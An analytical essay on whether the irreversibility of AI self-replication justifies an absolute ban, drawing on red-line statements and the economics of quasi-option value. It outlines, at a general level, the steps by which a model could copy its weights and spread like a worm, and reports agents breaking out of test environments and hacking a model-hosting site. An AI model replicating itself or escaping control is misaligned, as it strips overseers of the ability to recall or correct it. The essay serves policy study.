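# Does irreversibility justify an absolute ban on AI self-replication? Quasi-option value, precaution and red lines

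## Why is AI self-replication called a red line?

AI self-replication occurs when an AI system sets up a running copy of itself on another machine. It is uncontrolled when no human has approved it. Since 2024, several groups of scientists and campaigners have named uncontrolled self-replication as a possible red line for AI. A red line, or bright line, is a rule that forbids a named act or capability without weighing its benefits and drawbacks case by case. Most safety regulation does involve such weighing. A medicines agency, for example, judges each drug by comparing its benefits for patients with the harm it may do them.

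The usual reason for exempting self-replication from that kind of weighing is that it may be irreversible, meaning that it would be impossible to undo, or that undoing it would involve enough loss or risk of failure to matter to the decision. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible step should face a stricter test than a reversible one when waiting brings information. Some irreversible steps could still pass a stricter test, so justifying an absolute ban takes further argument.

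### What counts as self-replication

A modern AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them on specialised processors. To replicate, the system has to find a machine with enough computing power, gain access to it, copy the weights there and start the software, so that a second copy is running and able to act. That copy can then make further copies, much as a computer worm does. Researchers have tested models on steps like these in the laboratory.

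AI companies copy their own models every day without crossing anyone's red line. When demand rises, a company starts more copies of the same model, with identical weights, on more servers. Self-replication differs in who decides to make the copies and who keeps track of them, not in how many are running. The company chose the machines, pays for them, knows where they are and can switch them off. Even when routine software starts the copies, it is carrying out a human decision. Much the same is true when a person downloads a model that its developer has published and runs it at home, because a human made that copy.

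A company might allow an AI agent to start copies of itself on the company's servers to split up a large job. This is self-replication by the definition above, because the system sets up the copies, but it is not uncontrolled. An unqualified ban on self-replication would prohibit it.

### The Beijing wording

The clause that later campaigners cite comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and Western countries. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines in a short text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The line on autonomous replication or improvement rules out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers the creation of both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater abilities.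 The other four lines concern power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators about a system's ability to cross the other lines.

This clause forbids only unapproved copying. It allows a company to add servers, and it allows an engineer to tell a system to install itself on a second machine and help it do so. The requirement for human consent is absolute. On a literal reading, consent alone is not enough, because the signatories asked for both approval and assistance. An agent with standing permission to start copies whenever it needs them would have approval but not assistance. The signatories also did not specify whose approval counts, so it could come from the developer, a customer, or even someone who has stolen the weights and wants them to spread.

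The IDAIS signatories forbade certain power-seeking actions, but for copying they used the words "able to" and so forbade the ability itself. This makes the ban much wider, because a model that has never copied itself breaches it as soon as a test shows that it could do so unaided. The signatories also put the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

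The signatories cited catastrophic or even existential risks and loss of control as their reasons, but did not mention irreversibility. A year later, nine members of a World Economic Forum council, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, came closer to citing it in the Forum's *AI red lines*. They wrote that self-replication "undermines human control and can amplify harm", particularly if the systems evade shutdown. They separated red lines on how people use AI from red lines on how AI systems behave, and held that a line on behaviour applies whether or not a person has asked for the action. On that reading, the thief's approval would make no difference.

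The same article proposes that a red line should be clear, concern something obviously unacceptable, and apply everywhere. It concedes that some of its own examples fall short, and stresses that it is not advocating any of them as regulation. Self-replication is fairly clear if it means making exact copies, but less so if it extends to systems with "similar or greater abilities". It is also less obviously unacceptable than some other acts. A physical attack on a person is a harm in itself, whereas a second copy of a program on a second computer may hurt nobody until it does something damaging or somebody tries to switch it off and fails. The case for the red line therefore has to rest on what the copying may lead to, which is why irreversibility matters to the argument.

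### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). The signatories urged governments to agree internationally on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* counted more than 200 signatories at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and predicted that turning the call into action would be hard. More than 300 people have now signed.

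The Global Call's explanatory notes define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Their primary purpose is to prevent "the most severe and potentially irreversible harms". One example is a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The notes credit this ban to the Chinese and American scientists but omit their requirement of human assistance. The campaign itself endorses no specific red line. The notes thus cite irreversibility as a reason for red lines in general, and do not separately show that copies of an AI system would be impossible to recall.

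The campaign also appeals to irreversibility when its signatories write that governments must act before the window for meaningful intervention closes. The organisers add that waiting leaves less technical and political room to act, and they cite an expert forecast that AI systems might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median date of 2027. The same kind of reasoning can therefore be used to argue that developers should wait and regulators should hurry. These positions are consistent, since allowing self-replication and delaying a rule could both be hard to reverse, but they mean the argument cannot rest only on waiting until we know more.

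The Global Call's deadline for an enforceable agreement was always ambitious, and under the organisers' own timetable treaty talks would only begin at about that date. They hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a list. By the end of the year, they hoped, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would open them.

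### Where the appeal stands in late 2026

On 7 September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, also called on the countries that host AI development to agree on things the technology should never be permitted to do, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Two weeks later, 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission made a different request when they signed the statement in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable current models. By 24 September the coalition had grown to more than 27 heads of state and government, according to AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

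The leaders wrote that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution. Their statement doesn't mention self-replication or use the term "red line". The closest it comes to either is a proposal that the new institution should "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", whereas a red line would forbid crossing them.

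The leaders had recent cause for alarm. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI had just described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Breaking out may be a step towards self-replication, but it is a different act. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. On 23 September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which leaves little room for the treaty the red-lines campaign wants.

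Civil-society groups, meanwhile, had turned to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. The statement of 24 September, from AI Safety Connect and the two organisations that run the Global Call, CeSIA and The Future Society, recalls the end-of-2026 deadline, but its main demand is that governments limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked countries to press companies for an immediate limit. In July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders had also warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

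The Beijing text covers both copying and improving in a single sentence, and the campaigners have shifted their emphasis from copying to improving. They have also changed their demand from a ban "under any circumstances" to one that lasts "until it can be done safely". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who also signed the Global Call, has proposed something similar. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, describes his proposal as shared capability limits that would hold until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. A limit with an end condition is a postponement, which is what the economists' 1974 result was about.

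On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If states meet that deadline, the framework will arrive about eleven months after the date set in the Global Call.

### The argument in steps

None of these documents contains the irreversibility argument in full. The following version combines their reasons and applies them to uncontrolled self-replication.

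1. Copies cannot be recalled: once a system has spread without approval, nobody can find and remove every copy.
2. The harm is uncertain: nobody knows today whether such copies would do serious damage.
3. Researchers will know more later.
4. Abstaining in the meantime costs little.
5. Therefore governments should forbid the act.

The argument depends most on premise 1. If people could easily recall the copies, they could permit replication, watch what happened and reverse it if it went badly. Whether software that spreads can be recalled depends on computers, networks and the people who defend them, as discussed in the section "In what sense could AI self-replication be irreversible?" The section "What follows if the copies can be partly recalled?" then covers how much of the argument still holds under a weaker version of the premise.

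The argument also requires uncertainty about the harm, since a certain and grave harm would justify a ban without any appeal to waiting. The UN's scientific panel gives some support to premise 2. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that in June 2026 the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm and was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". The warning includes no probability of harm, and the section "What does the precautionary principle add?" covers decisions where nobody can supply one.

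The panel's finding fits less well with premise 3. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* announces that the panel will continue to publish assessments, so some knowledge will arrive while developers abstain. But if the systems change faster than the science, part of what researchers learn will concern models that are already out of date. Some facts about replication may also emerge only when it happens. "What is quasi-option value?" shows how to quantify the gain from being able to use later information, and "When is it worth waiting to learn more?" examines when the premise holds.

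Premise 4 looks strong largely because the Beijing wording exempts copying that a human has approved. Companies may still copy their models onto as many servers as they like, so they give up only unapproved copying. They would give up more if the ban covered the ability to replicate, or human-approved copying by agents. "Can irreversibility justify an absolute ban?" examines what a ban would require them to give up and whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The premises and the conclusion are in tension because, if researchers will know more later, a permanent ban prevents anyone from acting on what they learn. "How have bans on self-copying things been written and revised?" describes how rule-makers in other fields, and AI companies, have handled the same tension. "What does the argument support?" identifies which form of the conclusion the premises support.

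## What is quasi-option value?

The irreversibility argument depends on what a regulator could do with later knowledge. Suppose a government permits uncontrolled self-replication today, and next year researchers show that it is dangerous. If nobody can recall the copies, the government can no longer use the finding to prevent the harm, as it could have if it had waited. Quasi-option value (QOV) is the expected gain from being able to use later information, given that the decision maker has postponed the irreversible step.

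Economists first worked out quasi-option value for wilderness and forests. They can use it to calculate how much stricter the test for an irreversible step should be.

### The results of 1974

Arrow and Fisher (1974) began *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by criticizing pollution studies for treating damage as certain when it was a matter of probability. They then considered a tract of wilderness that a planner could develop now or later but could never restore once developed. They showed that preserving the land today is worth more to a planner who expects to learn its true value than to one who ignores that prospect. They called the difference quasi-option value.

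Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a piece of forest. Clearing it today brings a net benefit B₀ in the current period. In the next period the planner finds out which of two situations holds. With probability p the forest turns out to be precious, and having cleared it means a net loss, written as a negative number Bₓ. Otherwise clearing brings a gain, and on average the gain outweighs the loss. If the planner could put the forest back, today's decision would depend only on whether B₀ is positive. Since that is impossible, the planner should clear the forest today only if

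B₀ + pBₓ/(1 + r) > 0,

where r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Today's benefit has to cover the expected loss from being stuck with cleared land that ought to have stayed forest. The gain in the good case does not appear in the condition, because a planner who waits can still clear the forest then and collect it.

Claude Henry used the example of a ring road around Paris, whose planners had to decide whether to destroy public forests along the route. The usual method was to replace each uncertain cost and benefit with its expected value (its average weighted by probability) and treat that figure as certain. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) proved that planners who do this will take irreversible decisions more often than they should. He called this the irreversibility effect. Economists today use the name for the result that a rational decision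 maker commits less now if they expect better information later.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, built on both formulations and gave a short proof that the prospect of learning can raise the value of waiting but not the value of developing the land today. A planner who will learn the truth before choosing can pick the better option in each situation, and so expects the average of the best outcomes. A planner who will learn nothing has to pick one option for every situation, and so expects only the higher of the two options' averages, which by Jensen's inequality is never more than the first planner expects. Developing the land today is worth the same to both planners, because neither has any choice left afterwards.

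The argument for waiting doesn't require risk aversion. A risk-averse person would rather have 50 for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing, while a risk-neutral person doesn't mind which. Arrow, Fisher and Henry all obtained their results for risk-neutral planners, who care only about averages. Such a planner waits because waiting gives a better outcome on average, which makes the argument harder to dismiss as timidity. A risk-averse regulator has a further, separate reason for caution, which would apply even if nobody ever learned anything.

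Fisher and Hanemann acknowledge that the proof has limits. It covers only a choice between developing all of the land and none of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when a planner can develop the land by degrees. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that what the planner learns doesn't depend on whether development has begun, an assumption they call very important. It fits their case, because botanists learn about a wild plant by studying it, not by developing its habitat. It may fit AI systems less well, for reasons given in "When is it worth waiting to learn more?"

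### Traeger's three present values

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) uses a two-period model to separate several ideas that the earlier literature had conflated. In the first period, the decision maker either takes an irreversible step or holds back. Before the second period, the decision maker learns for certain whether the step would do good or harm. A decision maker who held back can then choose again, but one who took the step cannot undo it.

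Traeger assigns three values to holding back, depending on what the decision maker expects to be able to do later. In the symbols below, the 0 in brackets means holding back in the first period.

- Vⁿ(0) is the value of holding back if the choice is now or never.
- Vᵖ(0) is the value of holding back if the decision maker can postpone the step but expects to learn nothing in the meantime, and so will have to choose on today's estimates.
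- Vˡ(0) is the value of holding back if the decision maker can postpone the step and expects to know the truth before choosing.

Going ahead at once has the same value in all three cases, because no choice remains. Call it V(1). Three quantities then follow by subtraction:

- Net present value: NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0)
- Simple option value: SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)
- Quasi-option value: QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)

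The NPV is the value of acting now compared with never acting, and conventional cost-benefit analysts approve a project whenever its NPV is positive. The SOV is the value of still being able to act later, even if nobody learns anything. The QOV is the value that learning adds if the decision maker waits. Neither option value can be negative, because a decision maker can leave an option unused or ignore information.

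A decision maker who expects to learn should go ahead now only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides turns this into Traeger's rule: act now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to permit uncontrolled self-replication. The numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

Permitting replication now brings a benefit b = 20 in the first period, perhaps because AI systems can move to working machines during a breakdown without waiting for an engineer. Replication proves harmful with probability p = 0.1. The public gains G = 100 in the second period if replication is harmless and loses L = 500 if it is harmful. A regulator who waits gives up b but can still permit replication in the second period and obtain G in full. To keep the arithmetic simple, later gains and losses count as much as present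 ones.

| Choice | If harmless (chance 0.9) | If harmful (chance 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now | 20 + 100 = 120 | 20 − 500 = −480 | 60 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then permit | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Never permit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The NPV of permission is b + (1 − p)G − pL, which is 20 + 90 − 50 = 60. A regulator who waits and learns nothing would, on today's estimates, permit replication in the second period and lose only b, so the SOV is 60 − 20 = 40. A regulator who waits and learns the truth permits replication if it is harmless and refuses if it is harmful. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the QOV is 90 − 40 = 50.

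QOV and SOV together come to 90, which is more than the NPV of 60, so the regulator should wait. Under the conventional test, the regulator would have permitted replication, because 60 is greater than zero. A regulator who considered QOV but not SOV would have made the same mistake, because 60 is also greater than the QOV of 50. Traeger stresses that an NPV above the QOV is necessary but not sufficient for going ahead.

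In this example, permitting replication now is better than waiting if b + (1 − p)G − pL is greater than (1 − p)G. The terms in G cancel, leaving b > pL. Permission is therefore better whenever its immediate benefit exceeds 50, whatever the size of the later gain. If b = 60, permitting replication now would be worth 100, and waiting would be worth 90. The condition b > pL is Dasgupta's condition for the forest with the discount rate set to zero.

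Permission becomes the better choice if the regulator will know no more in the second period than in the first. The QOV is then zero, so waiting is worth only the SOV of 40, while permission is worth 60. By waiting, the regulator gives up 20 only to face the same gamble later. Permission is also better if everyone can be sure of removing the copies at no cost before they do damage. It would then be worth 20 + 90 = 110, and the regulator could learn the truth without giving anything up.

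QOV also depends on the chance of harm, p, but does not always rise with it. With the other numbers unchanged, permission beats waiting only when p is below 0.04, and the NPV of permission is positive only when p is below 0.2. The conventional test and Traeger's rule therefore both favour permission below 0.04 and both rule out permission now above 0.2, so quasi-option value changes today's decision only when p lies between those figures. QOV is greatest, at about 83, when p is one in six, because the later gamble then breaks even on average and learning the answer is most useful. At higher values of p, a regulator with no new information would refuse anyway, so learning helps only if it shows that replication is harmless.

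A regulator who never permits replication gets nothing in any of these cases. In the example, this is the worst of the four choices, worse even than permitting replication now, because the regulator gives up both the option to act later and the use of whatever researchers discover. A regulator gets the 90 only by waiting and being willing to permit replication later.

The example assumes that replication does no harm in the first period, so all of the loss L falls in the second. If the copies could do damage straight away, permission would be worth less than 60 and waiting would look better still. The example also assumes that information in the second period is perfect and arrives whatever the regulator decides. A test that missed some of the harm would make waiting less valuable. Finally, the example assumes that nobody can recall any of the copies, which the section "What follows if the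 copies can be partly recalled?" relaxes.

A less visible assumption is that the public loses only b by waiting. Traeger illustrates the loss from delay with a project that requires an outlay of 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Its NPV is 1. Postponement discounts everything by a factor β, so the SOV is β and the QOV is half of β. Waiting is better only if their sum exceeds the NPV, which requires β to be more than two-thirds. A sufficiently impatient decision maker should therefore go ahead at once, even though the value of learning is positive. In the self-replication example, permission would be better than waiting only if the decision maker were extremely impatient, counting later gains and losses at less than 40% of present ones.

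### Option values with similar names

Economists use "option value" for at least two other quantities, so it is easy to get the wrong answer by using a figure from one literature in another.

The oldest of them goes back to Burton Weisbrod in 1964. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describes it as an additional value that people place on keeping something available when unsure whether they will want it or whether it will still exist. Someone might pay to keep a national park open without knowing whether they will ever visit it, and might pay more than the visits are worth on average, much as people buy insurance. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a cost-benefit manual from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines this older option value as the difference between the most someone would pay in advance and the average benefit they can expect. It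 arises from risk aversion and involves no learning. QOV cannot be negative, but economists now generally agree that the older value can be, according to Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's option value comes from the study of business investment, and their 1994 book made it widely known. A firm is considering building a factory that it could not resell for what it cost, and the price of its product may rise or fall next year. The chance to invest resembles a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price, and the firm uses up that option if it builds today. Dixit and Pindyck measure the value of being able to wait by comparing the best the firm can do when it can invest now or later, after learning more, with the best it can do when it must invest now or never.

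In the worked example, a regulator who can wait and learn gets at most 90. If the choice were now or never, the best option would be to permit, which is worth 60. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the difference, 30. The QOV is 50 because it measures the value of learning to a regulator who has already decided to wait, and waiting without learning is worth 40. If b rose to 60, permitting now would become the right choice. The QOV would still be 50, but the Dixit–Pindyck value would drop to zero, because a regulator who should go ahead gains nothing from being allowed to wait.

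Fisher, one of the two economists who introduced quasi-option value, argued that it was equivalent to the Dixit–Pindyck value. His argument holds only if the decision maker would postpone the step with or without the prospect of learning. Otherwise, the terms he cancels when he subtracts one expression from another are not equal. The example doesn't meet this condition, since a regulator who expected to learn nothing would permit replication at once. Mensink and Requate pointed out in 2005 that the two values differ, and Traeger worked out the general relationship between them.

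The confusion persists in the OECD's chapter, which cites Traeger's proof that the concepts are distinct but then concludes that economists came to recognise them as the same. The chapter's formula for QOV subtracts the better of two immediate commitments, developing now or preserving for ever, from the value of waiting. In the worked example, this would give 30. That figure is not wrong, but a regulator who mistook it for Traeger's QOV and added the SOV of 40 would put the value of waiting at 70 instead of the correct 90.

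For a yes-or-no decision, the Dixit–Pindyck value is simpler to use. The decision maker waits if it is positive and otherwise applies the conventional test. Traeger recommends QOV and SOV when the decision maker also wants to see the parts of the trade-off. This is more useful for a disputed ban, because the two sides may agree about the losses from delay but disagree about how much anyone will learn.

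### How large is it in practice?

Applied estimates are scarce, and the researchers who made them measured different things. Fisher and Hanemann made an early one, which they call partly realistic and partly hypothetical, for a wild relative of maize that botanists found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant grows back every year, and breeders hoped to pass this trait on to ordinary maize, which farmers have to replant. Developing the plant's habitat would have ended that possibility. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit from a new crop. They put the expected future benefits at $3.1 billion a year for development and about $0.76 billion for preservation. The option value came to $328 million, roughly a tenth of the expected benefit of development. A planner who ignored learning would develop the land if doing so brought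 any advantage in the current period. One who took learning into account would require an advantage of more than $328 million, which is a substantial amount, but a profitable enough project would exceed it.

Costa Rica's forests are a more realistic case. In 2002, Bulte, van Soest and colleagues calculated in *Forest Conservation in Costa Rica* how much primary forest the country's humid region should keep. They treated the benefits people get without using the forest, such as the satisfaction of knowing that it exists, as uncertain and rising. Uncertainty strengthened the case for conservation considerably. But quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how fast its value will rise as forests become scarcer. The OECD notes that an earlier study of forests had a similar result, but that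 there is too little evidence to tell whether the finding is general. If it also holds for self-replication, regulators will gain more from better estimates of p, G and L than from refining the theory of waiting.

Economists asked residents near Clear Lake, Iowa, what they would pay for cleaner water. *The Dynamic Formation of Willingness to Pay* (Corrigan, Kling and Zhao, 2003) found that people who could put off the decision until they knew more would pay significantly less than people who had to decide now or never. *Willingness to Pay and the Cost of Commitment* (Corrigan, Kling and Zhao, 2008) estimated the size of this effect, called a commitment cost, which is the compensation people want for deciding today when they could have waited a year and learned more. According to the OECD, it came to more than 75% of what residents would pay on average, in a sample of only 158 people.

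The lake estimate is by far the largest relative to what is at stake, but it also comes from the setting least like a regulator's decision. It is based on a survey of what people said they would pay, and the OECD describes commitment cost as a parallel to QOV, not as the same thing. In the forest studies, the prospect of learning favoured the environment because the irreversible step was clearing the land. At Clear Lake, the commitment was to pay for an environmental improvement, so the prospect of learning counted against it. The argument for waiting supports whichever choice keeps the other one available, which need not be the greener or safer choice.

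Both emitting greenhouse gases and cutting emissions are hard to reverse, since the gases stay in the atmosphere and investments in cutting them are hard to recover. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) compared early, strict cuts in carbon dioxide with two decades of business as usual. It found that the irreversibility of the climate usually outweighed that of the investment. The option value of early cuts was about half their opportunity cost, which is the extra expected cost of choosing them over business as usual.

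### A correction to the rule, not an extra benefit

The OECD warns against treating QOV as another reason to hold back, alongside the direct benefits of preserving a forest or avoiding an accident. It quotes a textbook by the economist A. Myrick Freeman and colleagues, who call QOV "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". Decision makers who have already compared every sequence of choices, including waiting and then acting on what they learn, don't need to calculate QOV because they already know the best course.

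In the worked example, the value of waiting, 90, already includes the QOV of 50. A regulator who added the 50 again would value waiting at 140 and refuse permission unless b exceeded 100. The correct threshold is 50, so this double counting would make the irreversibility argument look twice as strong as it is. With b = 70, for example, the regulator would refuse permission even though permitting replication is worth 110 and waiting is worth 90.

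QOV lets a decision maker who has left learning out of the calculation correct for the omission. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, explains one version of the correction as a "shadow tax" on development, equal to the expected loss in cases where the decision maker would want to reverse the step but could not. In the example, the tax is pL = 50. A regulator who ignores learning values permission now at 60 and permission later at 40, and so would permit replication at once. The tax reduces the value of permission now to 10, so the regulator waits. This value has to be compared with that of permission later, because compared with never permitting replication, which is worth nothing, 10 would still seem to favor going ahead.

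The tax and the QOV are equal here because the choice is all or nothing and because a regulator with no new information would permit replication in the second period. They can differ when the regulator can permit a limited amount of replication. Graham-Tomasi shows that, under fairly general conditions, someone who expects to learn should then develop less at first than someone who does not, though not necessarily nothing. Arrow and Fisher likewise wrote in 1974 that an efficient policy would generally involve "some restriction of the activity".

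## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

Arrow and Fisher wrote of "some restriction" without specifying how much, or for which decisions. Economists who followed up the 1974 results found cases in which the prospect of learning justifies no restriction at all, and a few in which it justifies going faster. Most of these exceptions fit uncontrolled self-replication badly, but one might apply. If people can discover whether replication is dangerous only by letting it happen, they learn nothing by waiting.

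### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

The irreversibility effect holds when the choice is all or nothing. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved this for any improvement in information and any attitude to risk. Evidence counts as better if everyone who could use it would do at least as well with it as with the alternative. As in Fisher and Hanemann's proof, the effect holds because better evidence can help only a planner who has not yet taken the irreversible step.

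The case is different when a planner can choose how much to commit, because better information then has two opposing effects. It makes flexibility more valuable, which is a reason to commit less now. It also improves later decisions, which reduces future risk and lets the planner commit more now.

Epstein showed the conflict with a saver who divides their wealth among three periods. Spending in the first period is the irreversible step, because that money can't be recovered. Before the second period, the saver learns something about the return on savings. Spending less at first would leave them more to invest if the return turns out to be high, but Epstein found that their choice depends on their relative risk aversion, a measure of how fast extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer. If it is below one, the prospect of better information makes them save more. If it is above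 one, they save less, and at exactly one the information makes no difference.

His general condition covers all such cases. Let x be the amount committed in the first period, π the decision maker's belief in the second period, after the news arrives, and J(x, π) the best result they can then expect. The slope ∂J/∂x measures how much a little more commitment in the first period raises or lowers that result.

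- If ∂J/∂x is concave in π, better information never makes the decision maker commit more today, and usually makes them commit less.
- If ∂J/∂x is convex in π, better information never makes them commit less.
- If it is neither, some improvements in information raise today's commitment and others lower it.

A function is concave if its graph bends downwards, so that spreading out the inputs lowers the average output. Better evidence spreads out a regulator's beliefs, because a good test moves them close to certainty one way or the other. If the slope is concave in those beliefs, better evidence lowers the average later value of whatever the regulator commits today.

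The worked example, with its invented numbers, meets the condition. Suppose the regulator could permit any share x of replication, with gains and losses in proportion, and let π be the chance of harm after the news arrives. If π is below one in six, the regulator will permit everything in the second period anyway, so permitting slightly more today changes nothing later and the slope is zero. If π is above one in six, the regulator wants no replication but cannot undo what has already spread, and the slope is 100(1 − π) − 500π, which is negative. As π rises, the slope stays at zero and then falls steadily, so it is a concave function of π.

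If the regulator will learn the truth, π will end up at 0 or 1, so the average slope is 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 500 = −50. Its magnitude, 50, equals Graham-Tomasi's shadow tax and exceeds the immediate benefit of 20, so the regulator permits nothing today. A regulator who will learn nothing stays at π = 0.1, where the slope is zero, and permits everything.

Epstein found a similar result for a planner who can pave over farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farmland. The more the planner expects to know later, the less they pave now. Epstein also noticed that information affects a decision now only if it could change a later one. If two findings would lead the planner to do the same thing, the planner loses nothing by being unable to tell them apart. Likewise, a regulator has no reason to wait for a study of replication that would not change their mind.

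### How widely the effect holds

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether the prospect of scientific progress is a reason to use less, at the start, of a substance that may turn out to be toxic, such as asbestos or carbon dioxide. In their model, people use the substance in two periods, scientists learn in between how harmful it is, and the damage depends on the total that has built up.

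They found that expected scientific progress justifies using less of the substance today only if people's absolute prudence, P, is at least twice their absolute risk aversion, A. Both come from the function v that turns consumption into well-being. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, reflects how quickly extra consumption loses value, and absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, reflects how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. Better knowledge lets society use the substance more efficiently later, which makes people feel richer and inclined to consume more now. Risk aversion governs the strength of that effect. But better knowledge also makes later exposure vary more with the findings, which gives prudent people a reason to hold back.

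This condition is demanding. For people with constant relative risk aversion, it requires a coefficient below one, and Gollier and colleagues cite estimates from 0.1 to 100. They proved that the condition is also sufficient for small risks and for risks with two possible outcomes, like the one in the worked example. For risks of every kind, they could guarantee the result only within one family of utility functions. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) later concluded, similarly, that only a restricted class of preferences produces the effect for every kind of signal.

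In the model so far, people could make up later for using too much early on. Gollier and colleagues then added irreversibility by ruling out any removal of the substance beyond its natural decay. In a simulation with a coefficient of 0.5, better information cut first-period use from 10 to 4 without this constraint and to less than 2 with it. With a coefficient of 2, the two effects worked in opposite directions, and better information sometimes lowered early use and sometimes raised it.

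Fisher and Hanemann returned to defend the effect with Narain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002). They argued that the effect's critics had mistaken sufficient conditions for necessary ones, and that the effect can still hold when those conditions fail. The two sides disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. Gollier and colleagues asked when every improvement in information calls for restraint, while their critics asked whether restraint might still be right in a particular case.

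Narain and colleagues also reinterpreted Epstein's example of a firm that has to order machinery before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. Epstein had found that better information might lead the firm to order either more machinery or less. Narain and colleagues replied that neither choice is flexible in itself, because the firm can't change its order later. They judged flexibility by the range of output the firm can still produce. A small order leaves a wider range if workers can easily replace machines, and a large order does if they can't. In both cases, better information leads the firm to choose the order with the wider range. This preserves the effect, though partly by redefining flexibility.

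They accepted that Epstein's saver is a real exception but thought it was a special case. In their simulations, the saver reduced early savings only when unwilling to shift consumption between periods, and risk aversion was not the cause. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* makes much the same case in its summary and offers a more practical criterion. Under this criterion, the effect holds if information is worth more to a decision maker who has kept more flexibility.

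In *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) gave laboratory subjects a portfolio decision followed by an investment decision and varied how much the subjects would learn in between. Subjects who expected more information kept their first choice more flexible, as Henry had predicted. The experiment supports the theory as a description of people making small financial choices, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how much anyone will learn about AI.

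Most of this dispute does not apply to uncontrolled self-replication, because the choice is close to all or nothing. Paving a tenth of a field leaves the rest as it was, but permitting a tenth of uncontrolled replication may not keep it to a tenth, because the permitted copies can make the rest. Society also could not easily make up for early excess by using less later, as it can in the model of the toxic substance, because nobody would control the later rate. Information is clearly worth more to a regulator who has not yet released anything. The dispute matters more for copying that humans approve, which comes in degrees, and for copies that tend to die out, which the section "What follows if the copies can be partly recalled?" covers.

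### What caution commits people to

Holding back can also be hard to reverse. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes this problem for pollutants that accumulate. A government may want to emit less today in case the damage proves lasting, but it may also want to spend less on pollution controls in case the damage proves slight and it cannot get the money back. The wish to keep options open can therefore support either stricter or looser controls.

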